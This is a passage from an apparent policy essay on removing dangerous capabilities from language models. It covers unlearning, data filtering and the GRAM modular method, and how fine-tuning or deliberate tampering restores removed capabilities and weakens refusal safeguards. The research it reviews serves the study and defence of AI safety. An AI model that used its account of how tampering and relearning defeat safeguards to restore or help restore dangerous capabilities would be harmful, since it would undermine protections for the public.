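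This reduced compliance with dangerous requests from 22.5% to 3.9% in Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, which still answered all the matching harmless questions correctly. In Gemma-3-4B, the same method reduced compliance only from 30.6% to 23.3%. In a further test, the Qwen model complied with 1.5% of dangerous requests when they came alone, but 15.8% when a legitimate scientific example preceded them. The method can spare closely related knowledge, but a clinic could not assume that it would work on its own model.

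### "Everything but X"

Bogen and colleagues make the broadest criticism of unlearning as a policy tool. They argue that lawmakers expect unlearning to produce a model that can do "everything but X", and that no method can deliver this. A. Feder Cooper led the group of more than 30 computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, which includes James Grimmelmann, who had objected to clause 2 of the Kamp-Geer rule in 2011.

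They first distinguish removal from suppression. In their usage, a developer removes data by training a new model without it, or by a method with an equivalent guarantee. Most methods called unlearning are suppression, because they only make certain answers less likely. Suppression does not satisfy a law that requires the data to be removed, however reliably it prevents those answers.

But removing data does not reliably prevent the unwanted answers either. An image model trained only on freely licensed pictures could still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included people's holiday photographs from Disney parks. Similarly, a model might derive the formula of a toxic molecule from school chemistry. A developer could remove school chemistry too, but the model would then be much less useful.

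Capabilities are even harder to control because users bring their own information. If a nurse pasted a dosing table into a request, the model could still do the calculation even if unlearning had removed every dose from it. Someone trying to make a poison may already have most of the recipe and need help with one ordinary reaction. No change to the weights could block that answer for them without blocking it for everyone else.

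Bogen and colleagues compare this to what the computer scientist Ed Felten called the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". Nobody can design a bioweapon with a toaster, but it can do little except make toast. A computer is useful because people can turn it to almost any task, and nobody has found a simple way to exclude only the harmful ones. If general-purpose AI models are similar, the premise that a model stays useful without a named capability will often be false for broad capabilities such as chemistry.

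Unlearning researchers can answer parts of this criticism. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) state that suppression is their main goal, and they try to change the model's other behavior as little as possible. Their method estimates how each change to the weights would affect the model's answers on the whole retain set, then takes the step that most raises error on the forget set for a given amount of disturbance to those answers. It improves this trade-off on WMDP but has no formal guarantee. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also reports lower WMDP scores than RMU on two models, with slightly higher MMLU scores. These results count against the prediction by Bogen and colleagues that technical solutions were unlikely to improve much soon, but they do not solve the problem of users who supply the missing information themselves.

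To address the loss of useful knowledge, Li and colleagues suggest giving approved researchers the full model and everyone else the unlearned one, an approach close to Wybitul's credential checks. This makes it easier to accept that unlearning also removes some useful knowledge, because a virologist who needs it can apply for the full model. But it takes away from ordinary deployers the choice on which the Kamp-Geer bargain is based.

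The criticism is strongest against a law that treats unlearning as proof that a capability is gone. Bogen and colleagues themselves suggest that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, rather than insist on perfect results. That standard fits a presumption of care much better than a refund-only rule, under which the quality of the developer's work would not matter once the switch had qualified.

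## Training a model so that capabilities can be taken out

A developer can plan for removal before training begins instead of using unlearning on a finished model. Data filtering leaves out the text on a subject, so the model never learns from it. Gradient routing keeps the text but steers much of what the model learns from it into a small group of weights, which the developer can delete later. Both methods come closer to the Kamp-Geer rule than unlearning does, because they are meant to produce a model that lacks the capability altogether.

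### Leaving text out of the training data

The simplest filter looks for suspicious words. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used one to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model with 6.9 billion weights. An AI model read 15,231 papers on the subject and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The final list had 6,178 terms, and the filter removed any training document that contained at least two of them.

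In testing, this word list caught 98% of the unwanted documents (its recall), and 44% of the documents it flagged were actually unwanted (its precision). More than a third of the test documents concerned the unwanted subject. Such documents are much rarer on the open web, so a larger share of what the filter removed there was probably harmless.

The filter removed 8.4% of the web documents collected for training, or about 35 million. Some of these contained information a clinic would want its model to know, since the filter's word list included terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies". A second AI model can read the documents flagged by the word list and keep the harmless ones. One version of this two-stage filter removed only 0.9% of the web documents, but it was not part of the main tests.

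The researchers measured the effect with the WMDP biology questions, after dropping 405 that three other models could answer without seeing the question. On the rest, the model with the strictest filter scored 35%, compared with 43% for an unfiltered one. In a harder version, the model had to rate each answer separately, without comparing them. Filtering lowered that score from 36% to 24%, about what guessing would give. It lowered the score on MMLU, the general test, by less than two points.

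Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The main burden is training, because each set of capabilities needs its own run. One run took about five days on 128 high-end chips and produced a model much weaker than a commercial one. To offer every combination of four optional subjects, a developer would need 16 runs, or about 80 days on the same machines.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering more precise by removing words and phrases instead of whole documents. They targeted medicine, so their experiment is close to the clinic's problem. If a page about something else mentioned inserting a catheter, the filter hid that phrase from the model and kept the rest of the page. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000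 of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about 1/30.

The model scored close to chance on medical exam questions and slightly worse than usual in biology, but no worse in other subjects. It often answered health questions with nonsense or fluent errors, such as listing heart disease as a cause of dry lips. Rathi and Radford could correct this by training it to refuse. It then refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. However, a filtered model was poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily give it different rules for the two.

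### Confining a subject to part of the network

During training, a computer calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on the current text. These figures make up the gradient, and training normally uses them to adjust every weight. Gradient routing, which a team led by Alex Cloud proposed in 2024, blocks some of these adjustments depending on what the text is about.

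Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. They tested it by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights that they trained on the English Wikipedia. In every layer they set aside a small group of weights for biology, consisting of 64 of the 4,096 artificial neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between words. They then treated each article according to its label:

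| Article | Weights that help predict the text | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the biology weights |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the biology weights | All except the biology weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the researchers set the biology weights to zero. The rest of the model could work without them because it had been trained to do so on the articles labelled as other subjects. Only a tenth of the articles outside biology needed that label.

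Unlabelled articles can change any weight, but once the labelled articles have made the biology weights good at biology, unlabelled text on the subject mostly changes those same weights. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. A filter that missed the same 144 million tokens would have let the model learn from all of them.

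In the Wikipedia test, Shilov and colleagues compared the method with two filters. One removed only biology articles, and the stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, their model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model and more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. Training it to the same level of general knowledge took about 6% more computation, though the paper also gives a figure of 5%.

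One training run thus produces two models, one with biology and one without. This is enough for a developer who wants to withhold a single subject, but a deployer who wants to choose among several subjects needs more compartments.

### How GRAM works

Roland and colleagues published such a method in July 2026, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). It is the method behind the model with 16 configurations that Anthropic described. GRAM adds small modules to every layer of a language model, one for each optional subject. The layer's general block and its modules each calculate a result from the same input, and the layer adds up the results from the parts that are on:

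h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + m₄E₄(h_in) + m₅E₅(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers entering the block and h_out is the list leaving it. E₁ is the general block, and E₂ to E₅ are the four modules. Each m is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. If E₂ is the virology module, a laboratory that needs only virology would set m₂ to 1 and m₃, m₄ and m₅ to 0. Changing these settings does not require retraining the model.

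The model trains on batches, groups of passages that it processes before its weights change. What happens depends on the subject of the batch:

- Core batches contain general text. The general weights make the predictions and learn from them. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen module also takes part and learns.
- Auxiliary batches contain text on one optional subject, such as virology. The general weights and the virology module make the predictions together. The module always learns from the batch, while the general weights learn from only about half of these batches.

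These proportions come from the main test and can be changed. In Anthropic's short description of GRAM, the general weights are frozen whenever the model learns from virology text, which would isolate virology more strictly than the researchers did.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues score their models with the compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one of the same size trained on all the text:

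compute ratio = S(loss of the tested model) ÷ S(final loss of the ordinary model)

The loss is the error in predicting text on a particular subject, and S is the number of training steps the ordinary model needed to reach that loss. To find S, the researchers measure the ordinary model's loss about 100 times during training and fit a smooth curve to the results.

Suppose an ordinary model's loss on virology papers is 2.40 after 6,000 training steps and 2.28 when training ends after 10,000. A GRAM model with virology switched off also has a loss of 2.40. Its compute ratio is 6,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.6, which means it predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The ratio should be close to 1 for a retained subject and as low as possible for a removed one.

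Because models improve fastest early in training, a compute ratio of 0.6 in this example corresponds to a prediction loss only about 5% higher than the ordinary model's, not to losing 40% of its virology knowledge. That average can hide a bigger drop in specialist knowledge. When Roland and colleagues examined individual sentences, the extra errors fell mainly on technical terms such as "latency" and "fission", while common words were about as easy to predict as before. A legislature that wrote a compute ratio into a statute would be limiting how well a model predicts text, which is only indirect evidence of what someone could do with it.

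### What the GRAM tests found

The researchers began with a small model trained on children's stories. The stories covered 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. One test story began with a character, Samuel, waking before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The model put a small glowing alien in the yard when the module for alien stories was on. When that module was off, the model had Samuel look out of the window and see tiny robots working in the fields.

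Without the module, the model filled in something else that fitted the story instead of refusing to continue or leaving a gap. A clinic's model might likewise fill in a missing drug dose with something plausible.

On average, removed topics in this test had a compute ratio of 0.77, almost the same as the 0.78 for models trained without them. Retained topics had a ratio of 0.95. The researchers also tried up to 20 removable topics. General performance stayed roughly the same, though the removed topics became slightly less well isolated. A developer could therefore probably let users turn off more than four subjects, at least if the subjects are as easy to tell apart as story topics.

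GRAM isolates a subject more strictly when the general weights learn from auxiliary batches less often. When they never did, removed story topics scored 0.69 and retained ones 0.88. When they always did, the scores rose to 0.89 and 1.04. A developer who wants to remove a capability more thoroughly must therefore accept some loss of quality when it is on. Most customers would notice only the quality, so a safe harbor would need to set a minimum standard for removal.

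The main test used models with 800 million weights and four realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialist code. Each module was about 6% the size of the model. Switching a module off removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as leaving the subject's text out of training, and general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's. With its module on, virology scored about 0.98. A developer could also run a module at partial strength by setting its m between 0 and 1.

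Roland and colleagues reported results for six of the 16 settings: no modules on, each module alone, and all four together. The result with all four on is encouraging because the model performed as well on virology as it did with only the virology module on, even though it had never trained with all four on. The other ten settings probably give similar results, but a deployer using one would be inferring this from the six reported.

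A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in most of this test. The researchers trained a model on general text only, froze it, and trained a small add-on, known as a LoRA adapter, for each subject. But when all four adapters ran together, performance fell in every category. Adapters would suit a developer whose customers each need one extra subject, while GRAM looks better for customers who want several.

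GRAM had a clearer advantage when labels were missing. In a separate test with 400-million-weight models, the researchers hid half of the labels. Filtering and adapters treated unlabelled virology as general text, and their models scored 0.85 on the removed subjects. GRAM let every module learn from unlabelled text, and its models scored 0.60 on those subjects, apparently because of absorption. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 versus 0.99 for filtering.

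This result matters because no developer can label all its training text correctly. But the researchers removed labels at random, while real filters make systematic mistakes. A word list might miss most virology written in Portuguese, for example, so the module would have few labelled examples of it to learn from. Roland and colleagues say they want to study such errors next.

Finally, they trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size, and performance on the removed subjects fell further behind the ordinary model's as the models grew. One likely reason is that a small model improves at virology mostly by getting better at general English, which it can learn from any text, while a larger model gets more of its improvement from facts found only in virology papers.

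The researchers did only one run at 5 billion weights, and its score for retained virology was unusually high because they had changed how they combined updates during training without adjusting another setting to match. The compute ratio also compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. In absolute terms, larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they had supposedly lost. Someone planning an attack cares about how much the model helps, even if a version they cannot use would help far more.

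### The gap between these tests and a commercial product

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Nobody has tested it at the scale of a leading model, and the researchers acknowledge that using it would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

The tests also stopped before instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests. Every model a clinic is likely to buy has been through this. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning would strengthen or erode the separation between modules. If the tuning examples included medical conversations, the general weights could learn some medicine from them. The evidence for filtering is better on this point, because Rathi and Radford gave their models chat training and the models still answered medical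 questions badly.

The GRAM tests measured only how well models predict text, not whether they can do tasks such as planning an experiment or finding a flaw in a program. Prediction loss usually tracks task performance reasonably well, but a developer claiming immunity would need to test the model on the tasks themselves.

### Which capabilities can be separated?

All of these methods need someone to decide which text teaches the unwanted capability. That is hard when the same text also teaches something useful. Ronchetti gives three reasons why harmless and dangerous uses of a field become entangled inside a model:

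- They share vocabulary and grammar. A patch for a security flaw and an attack on it mention the same system functions.
- The model's early layers process both in much the same way, and the differences appear mainly in later layers.
- A network stores more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart, so unrelated concepts share the same neurons.

GRAM could reduce the third problem by giving a subject its own neurons. It cannot do much about shared vocabulary, because the training text already contains both uses.

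O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being offensive. Their own biology results fit the first claim. For the second, they examined models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. Prompts containing several bad examples could still get those models to misbehave, and filtering did not consistently make them harder to retrain. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* similarly says that filtering may do more to prevent help with weapons than to prevent offensive text.

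The table applies this distinction to four capabilities. Only the virology row is based on direct tests of removal, and the other rows are inferred from where a model would learn the capability.

| Capability | Where a model learns it | What else would probably go | Prospect of clean removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced virology | A small, recognisable body of papers | Some knowledge of vaccines and infections | Good in small models |
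| Cyberattack skills, keeping defence | The same code, manuals and research that teach defence | Much of the ability to defend | Poor |
| Persuasion | Advertisements, speeches, letters, fiction and everyday argument | The ability to write for a particular reader | Very poor |
| Long-term planning | Code, recipes, project plans and almost any account of people pursuing a goal | Most work that takes several steps | Very poor |

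Virology is the most favourable case for removing a capability, though even there the boundary with other subjects is imperfect. In the Wikipedia experiment, leaving out only the biology articles made the model worse at neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry. A vaccine company would not accept that loss, though a hospital might.

In cybersecurity, attack and defence often differ only in purpose. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs offensive skills with defensive ones, such as developing malware with developing security tools. The definitions of these two differ only in whether the software is for offensive or defensive operations. The paper also pairs gathering information about a target with monitoring one's own systems for threats. As in virology, a switch could disable the offensive skill in each pair and keep the defensive one only by detecting the user's intentions.

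GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers about security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, so turning it off removed knowledge useful to both attackers and defenders. The general weights were trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary program code, and a model that can read and write code well may be able to find security flaws without having studied security. Removing coding as well would solve that problem, but many customers buy a model mainly to write code.

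Nobody appears to have built a removable module for persuasion or long-term planning, and it is hard to see what text would go into one. Letters asking patients to attend screening appointments use persuasion, as do fraudulent emails. Planning is even more widespread, since a model uses it to organise a week's appointments or a long computer attack. For skills this general, restricting what the model can do looks more promising than changing what it knows. A deployer could deny it access to email, or require a person to approve its work after every ten steps.

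The clinic's case falls between virology and planning, because knowledge of drug doses is precise but appears throughout medical writing. A filter that hid only doses would probably harm the clinic's letters less than one that hid all of medicine. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about the removed subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This is a weakness when a user already has dangerous papers, but it is what the clinic wants, because the model could copy a dose from the doctor's notes without having learned doses in training. Nobody seems to have tested this for prescriptions.

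### Could a model work out what is missing?

Models can learn from surprisingly little text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French because some of the English documents it was trained on quoted a few words of French. A stronger model might also reason from general science to the removed subject.

As models improve, filtering training data is likely to hold up better for experimental biology than for cybersecurity. Some biological facts come only from experiments. If a laboratory discovered by trial and error which of a thousand mutations helps a virus survive, a model could not deduce the answer from a biology textbook, though it might suggest a better order for testing them. A software flaw, however, is in the program itself, so a capable model can read the code, guess where the mistake is and run a test, even if its training data never described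 an attack.

Existing experiments cannot show how quickly this protection would weaken. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and none of the GRAM models was strong at reasoning.

When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could keep learning and rederive missing knowledge. Someone replied that a provider could watch for users who supplied a model with large amounts of virology and stop the model before it gave dangerous instructions. Even without monitoring, the reply added, an attacker would need more computing to make the model rederive the knowledge than to have it recall the answer.

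The monitoring argument applies only to hosted models. The cost argument applies to both hosted and open-weight models, but it supports a weaker claim than removal, because computing gets cheaper and people can keep using a downloaded model indefinitely. The developer of an open-weight model could truthfully say that it had made a capability more expensive to use. Before claiming to have removed it, the developer would also need to test what the model could work out with plenty of time and ordinary reference books.

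### Who holds the switch

Under the Kamp-Geer rule, the customer decides what to disable, but the designers of these methods mostly expect the provider to decide. Roland and colleagues describe GRAM as a way for providers to offer dangerous capabilities only to authorised users. Anthropic gives the example of a model version with advanced virology capabilities for a vetted biosecurity laboratory. Shilov and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, would reserve the full model for trusted users.

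Wybitul proposes that a module also act as an alarm. The model would be trained to activate its virology module whenever an answer required that knowledge. A separate program would detect the activation, check the user's credentials, and stop the answer if the user had none for virology. The design is still theoretical, and the clinic would have no decision to make under it.

Data filtering can support a similar arrangement. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider train a model without dangerous knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database, which the model may consult only when serving a trusted user. Switching the capability on or off would then mean changing an ordinary permission, which is much easier to test than a change in the weights. But the model might use a database less well than knowledge it had learned in training.

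Designers have a good reason to keep control with the provider. A switch that any customer can turn back on does nothing to stop a customer who wants to cause harm. The clinic has the opposite problem, because it wants less capability than the provider is willing to sell. A hosted service could meet both needs by requiring two permissions for each module:

m = p × d

Here p is 1 if the provider allows the customer to use the module, and d is 1 if the deployer wants it on. The module runs only if both are 1. The clinic could set d to 0 for the dosing-advice module and know that it was off. An unvetted customer could not turn on the virology module by setting d to 1. Since all GRAM settings use the same stored model, the provider could offer these choices without running a separate model for each customer.

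This arrangement would justify the Kamp-Geer bargain for only some capabilities. If the provider allows dosing advice and the clinic leaves it on, the clinic has made the kind of choice that clause 1 relies on. If the provider unlocks virology for a customer with forged credentials, its vetting has failed, and offering a switch is no reason to excuse the provider.

An open-weight model cannot have two permissions, because whoever downloads it controls both. Roland and colleagues suggest that the developer delete the dangerous modules before release, but an honest laboratory that downloaded the same file would also lose the model's virology capabilities.

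## Whether fine-tuning brings a disabled capability back

Suppose a clinic disables dosing advice in its model, then fine-tunes the model on 1,000 old letters so that new letters match the house style. If this training also restores the dosing advice, the clinic bears a risk it thought it had removed. The argument for the safe harbor assumes that a disabled capability stays off until the deployer chooses to restore it. Experiments since 2024 suggest that whether it stays off depends mainly on how the developer disabled it. Capabilities suppressed by unlearning usually return after a little training, but a model needs much more training to gain a capability it never learned.

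### How to measure restoration

A restoration test has a fixed budget of text and training steps, where each step adjusts the weights once. The tester fine-tunes the disabled model within that budget and then tests the capability again.

Fine-tuning can teach a model a new capability as well as revive a disabled one, so the tester again needs a comparison model that never had the capability. Suppose fine-tuning raises a disabled model's score on virology questions from 25% to 45%. If the comparison model also reaches 45% after the same training, the disabled model probably had nothing left to revive. If the comparison model reaches only 30%, the other 15 points probably come from knowledge that was still in the disabled model's weights.

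An early and influential test avoided the need for a second model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, collected facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They made the language model Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, fine-tuned it on 628 and tested it on 157 others. Since the 628 facts could not teach the model the other 157, anything it recovered must have stayed in the weights. They reported a recovery rate:

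recovery rate = score of the unlearned model after fine-tuning ÷ score of the original model after the same fine-tuning

A rate near 100% means that unlearning hid the facts without removing them. Even if the facts were completely removed, the rate would be above zero, because the model would guess some answers correctly.

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method tested, including RMU. This held for the event dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the event dates so strongly that the model's score on material it should have kept fell to 25%, fine-tuning recovered most of the forgotten dates.

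The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which the model had learned only through fine-tuning. Two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate for these below 35%. A developer who tests a switch on invented facts could therefore overestimate how long it will last.

Fine-tuning a model on part of a disabled capability and testing it on the rest works for separate facts but not for skills. Practice on some programming tasks helps with all the others, so a tester could not tell whether the model had recovered the ability to program or learned it again. Testing a skill requires comparing the model with one that never had it.

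### How much training it takes

Later experiments measured how large the budget has to be. Shilov and colleagues disabled biology in their small Wikipedia model in four ways, then fine-tuned each version on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did. The last column compares the amount of biology text needed with the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the full training data.

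| How biology was disabled | Training steps needed | Biology tokens needed | Share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 10% |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Filtering out neighbouring subjects as well | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

Undoing RMU took a tenth of the biology text that an ordinary model trains on, whereas undoing the other methods took about two-thirds of that text, so the model was learning most of the subject from scratch. Selective Gradient Masking may look slightly better here than it is, because the model trained with it was a little weaker overall. Its advantage over a filtered model of equal general ability disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning.

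O'Brien and colleagues tested larger models with more fine-tuning, training their filtered models on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats over 10,000 steps. The models still resisted, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. This was the largest such test among the studies they compared, but it took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Originally training one of the models took more than 400 times as many chip-hours. A small group with a modest budget could therefore do much more fine-tuning than the researchers did.

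Roland and colleagues used a much smaller sample of half a million tokens, about an eightieth of the text available on each subject. Fine-tuning on it reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt unlearning, while GRAM's resistance stayed close to that of data filtering. Resistance increased with model size up to 5 billion weights. Some of that increase comes from the design of the test, because the fine-tuning sample stayed the same size while the original training data grew. The researchers expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore a capability even in a filtered model.

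McKinney and colleagues also found that none of the three unlearning methods they tested withstood fine-tuning: their own Gauss-Newton method, RMU and ELM. After 200 training steps of eight passages each, the language model Zephyr-7B regained nearly all of its performance on the WMDP biology questions. The researchers say their method does not protect an open-weight model.

### Why unlearning is fragile

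O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 analysis that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning, so further training may restore a disabled capability just by breaking the wrapper. Researchers have since tried to explain what the wrapper consists of.

One explanation concerns the model's activations. Across many texts, they vary mostly along a few main directions, which reflect patterns that the texts share. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that unlearning mainly changes the model along these directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of the change. Changes along the many minor directions last longer. They derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that retraining reverses:

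share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−c·σ²·T)

Here σ² measures how much the activations vary along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c·σ² is 0.05 for a main direction and 0.0005 for a minor one, 50 steps of retraining reverse about 92% of the change along the main direction and 2.5% along the minor one. The formula relies on a simplified, linear model of training, but it matches the measured pattern.

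Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They argue that how long unlearning lasts depends more on which weights it changes than on how far it moves them. Researchers had previously suggested that unlearning lasts longer if it moves the weights further from their original values. Training can adjust a weight only if the training text activates the part of the network that feeds it. Training on ordinary letters can therefore reverse changes to weights that every text uses, but will leave almost untouched any changes to weights that matter for virology and are rarely active for other text.

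Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a score that predicts, without any retraining, how well unlearning will last. Across 30 unlearned models, the score correlated at −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that returned, compared with −0.36 for distance alone. A correlation of −1 would mean the score ranked the models perfectly. A regulator could use such a score to identify weak switches before paying for a full test. The score is much less good at ranking the common methods against one another.

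Sentence structure also seems to matter. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much accidental restoration to harmless text that has the same grammatical form as the forgotten text, because both change the weights in similar directions. If so, the clinic's own letters could be unusually good at reviving the capability, since a letter that properly records "Mrs Lee takes 5 mg each evening" has much the same form as a dosing recommendation. One proposed remedy, according to *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), is to reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning. That paper studies the same problem in networks that store facts as links between entities.

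In all of these explanations, unlearning changes parts of the network that also process ordinary text. They also help explain why filtering lasts longer, because a filtered model has no hidden virology knowledge that fine-tuning on ordinary text could uncover.

### Unlearning methods that last longer

Xiao and colleagues used their findings to design Minor Component Unlearning, which concentrates the changes along the minor directions. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's method, fine-tuning on four-fifths of the forgotten facts and testing the model on the rest. The table compares RMU with their most durable combination of techniques.

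| Forgotten facts | Original score | RMU, before and after fine-tuning | Best combination, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 25.9%, then 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 22.8%, then 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0%, then 64.3% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

The best combination kept scores close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model lost less than two points on MMLU, the general test. This is a large improvement on the 2024 results.

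Minor Component Unlearning accounts for only part of the improvement in resistance to fine-tuning. Most of it came from an earlier technique, which filters the main directions out of each change to the weights. When the researchers added Minor Component Unlearning to RMU alone, the cybersecurity score after fine-tuning fell only from 54.6% to 53.9%. The result can also depend on how many directions the developer excludes. On biology, excluding two instead of eight raised the score after fine-tuning from 26.4% to 36.7%. A developer would have to tune the method for each subject and then test the result.

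Chen and colleagues took a blunter approach, setting to zero the weights most specific to the subject being removed. In Qwen2.5-14B, a larger language model, this reduced the WMDP cybersecurity score from 58.3% to 42.9%, and harmless fine-tuning did not raise it again. The same fine-tuning raised the score of a model treated with RMU from 47.9% to 55.2%. However, the model with the zeroed weights lost 12 points on MMLU and still scored far above chance on cybersecurity.

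A method that Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues developed against toxic language also resisted retraining on 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones. This is weak evidence about whether retraining would bring back dosing advice or virology, because the training sets were tiny, the models were small, and a habit of using toxic language differs from knowledge of a subject.

### Accidental restoration

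*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accidental from malicious tampering. Accidental tampering happens when someone adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards, as with the clinic's letters.

Unlearning often fails even this mild test. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used five common methods to make a small Llama model forget a set of facts, then trained the model on 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers from a public collection. Most of the unlearned models recovered the facts. McKinney and colleagues found that training on Wikipedia articles returned models treated with RMU or ELM to their original WMDP biology scores. The Gauss-Newton method resisted training on Wikipedia better, but not training on harmless virology and biology papers, which are closer to what a medical customer would use.

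Fine-tuning on unrelated material can restore a model's ability to reproduce text it was made to forget, and a comparison with a model that never saw the text shows that the fine-tuning isn't teaching it. Chen and colleagues measured how much text about invented authors a small Llama model could reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.105 after unlearning with a method called RMU, and 0.412 after fine-tuning on unrelated material. A model trained without those authors scored 0.064 before the same fine-tuning and 0.063 after it.

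Data filtering holds up much better under fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text, the models' knowledge of biological threats did not change. Circuit breaking, which like RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on a forbidden subject, quickly stopped working under the same training.

A deployer that plans to fine-tune should therefore prefer a model whose developer left the capability out of training. If the only available model had the capability removed by unlearning, the clinic needs to repeat the dosing test after every round of fine-tuning, including rounds unrelated to medicine.

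### Restoration by the deployer

A deployer may also want the capability back. A hospital might buy a model with dosing advice turned off, then train it on its own dosing tables because its pharmacists asked for the feature. This is consistent with the premise that a capability stays off until the deployer decides otherwise, since the hospital made that decision. How courts treat a customer who changes a product is a separate legal question.

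After an accident, it can be difficult to prove why the capability returned. The hospital might say that it restored the capability unintentionally, while the developer might say that the hospital did so on purpose. Both accounts are plausible if the switch relied on unlearning, because harmless fine-tuning can bring the capability back just as deliberate retraining can. With a filtered model, the hospital's account would be much harder to believe. A hosted provider that offers fine-tuning can keep the training file as evidence, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such record.

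A vendor between the developer and the clinic might fine-tune the model for all its medical customers and restore dosing advice as a side effect, while the clinic relies on the developer's statement that the capability is off. A safe harbor would need to require whoever fine-tunes the model to retest it and pass on the result.

### Restoration by a stranger

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can choose the training text, make as many attempts as they like and keep the best result. A person trying to start an epidemic would have no reason to stop training after 200 steps just because a researcher did. They need only one attempt to succeed, so the average result is a poor measure of the danger.

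Hossain and colleagues estimated this worst case for a different safeguard, training models to refuse harmful requests. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models and tried many settings for each. They counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, since a broken model would be little use to an attacker. They rated how fully and usefully the models answered harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. The most harmful result for every model was above 0.74, even for the five that other researchers had strengthened against tampering.

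These results show how much a safeguard can weaken when testers search for the most effective attack instead of running one standard test. They do not show that a filtered model would do equally badly, because refusal leaves the knowledge in place. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of earlier work on defences against fine-tuning. That work often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

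Filtering the training data or deleting a module mainly makes the capability harder and more expensive for a downloader to restore. The downloader has to find suitable text, pay for the training and check that the model has learned something useful. This could stop a person with little money or skill, but the budgets in published tests are too small to show that it would stop a well-funded group.

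### Why a hosted provider can reapply unlearning

A provider that keeps control of the weights can repair an unlearned model after each fine-tune. McKinney and colleagues do this by saving the change that unlearning made to every weight, then adding it to the fine-tuned model:

new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

Suppose a weight was 0.50 in the original model and 0.42 after unlearning, so the saved change is −0.08. If the weight is 0.53 after a customer's fine-tuning, the provider adds the saved change to get 0.45. Doing this throughout the network takes far less computation than repeating the unlearning.

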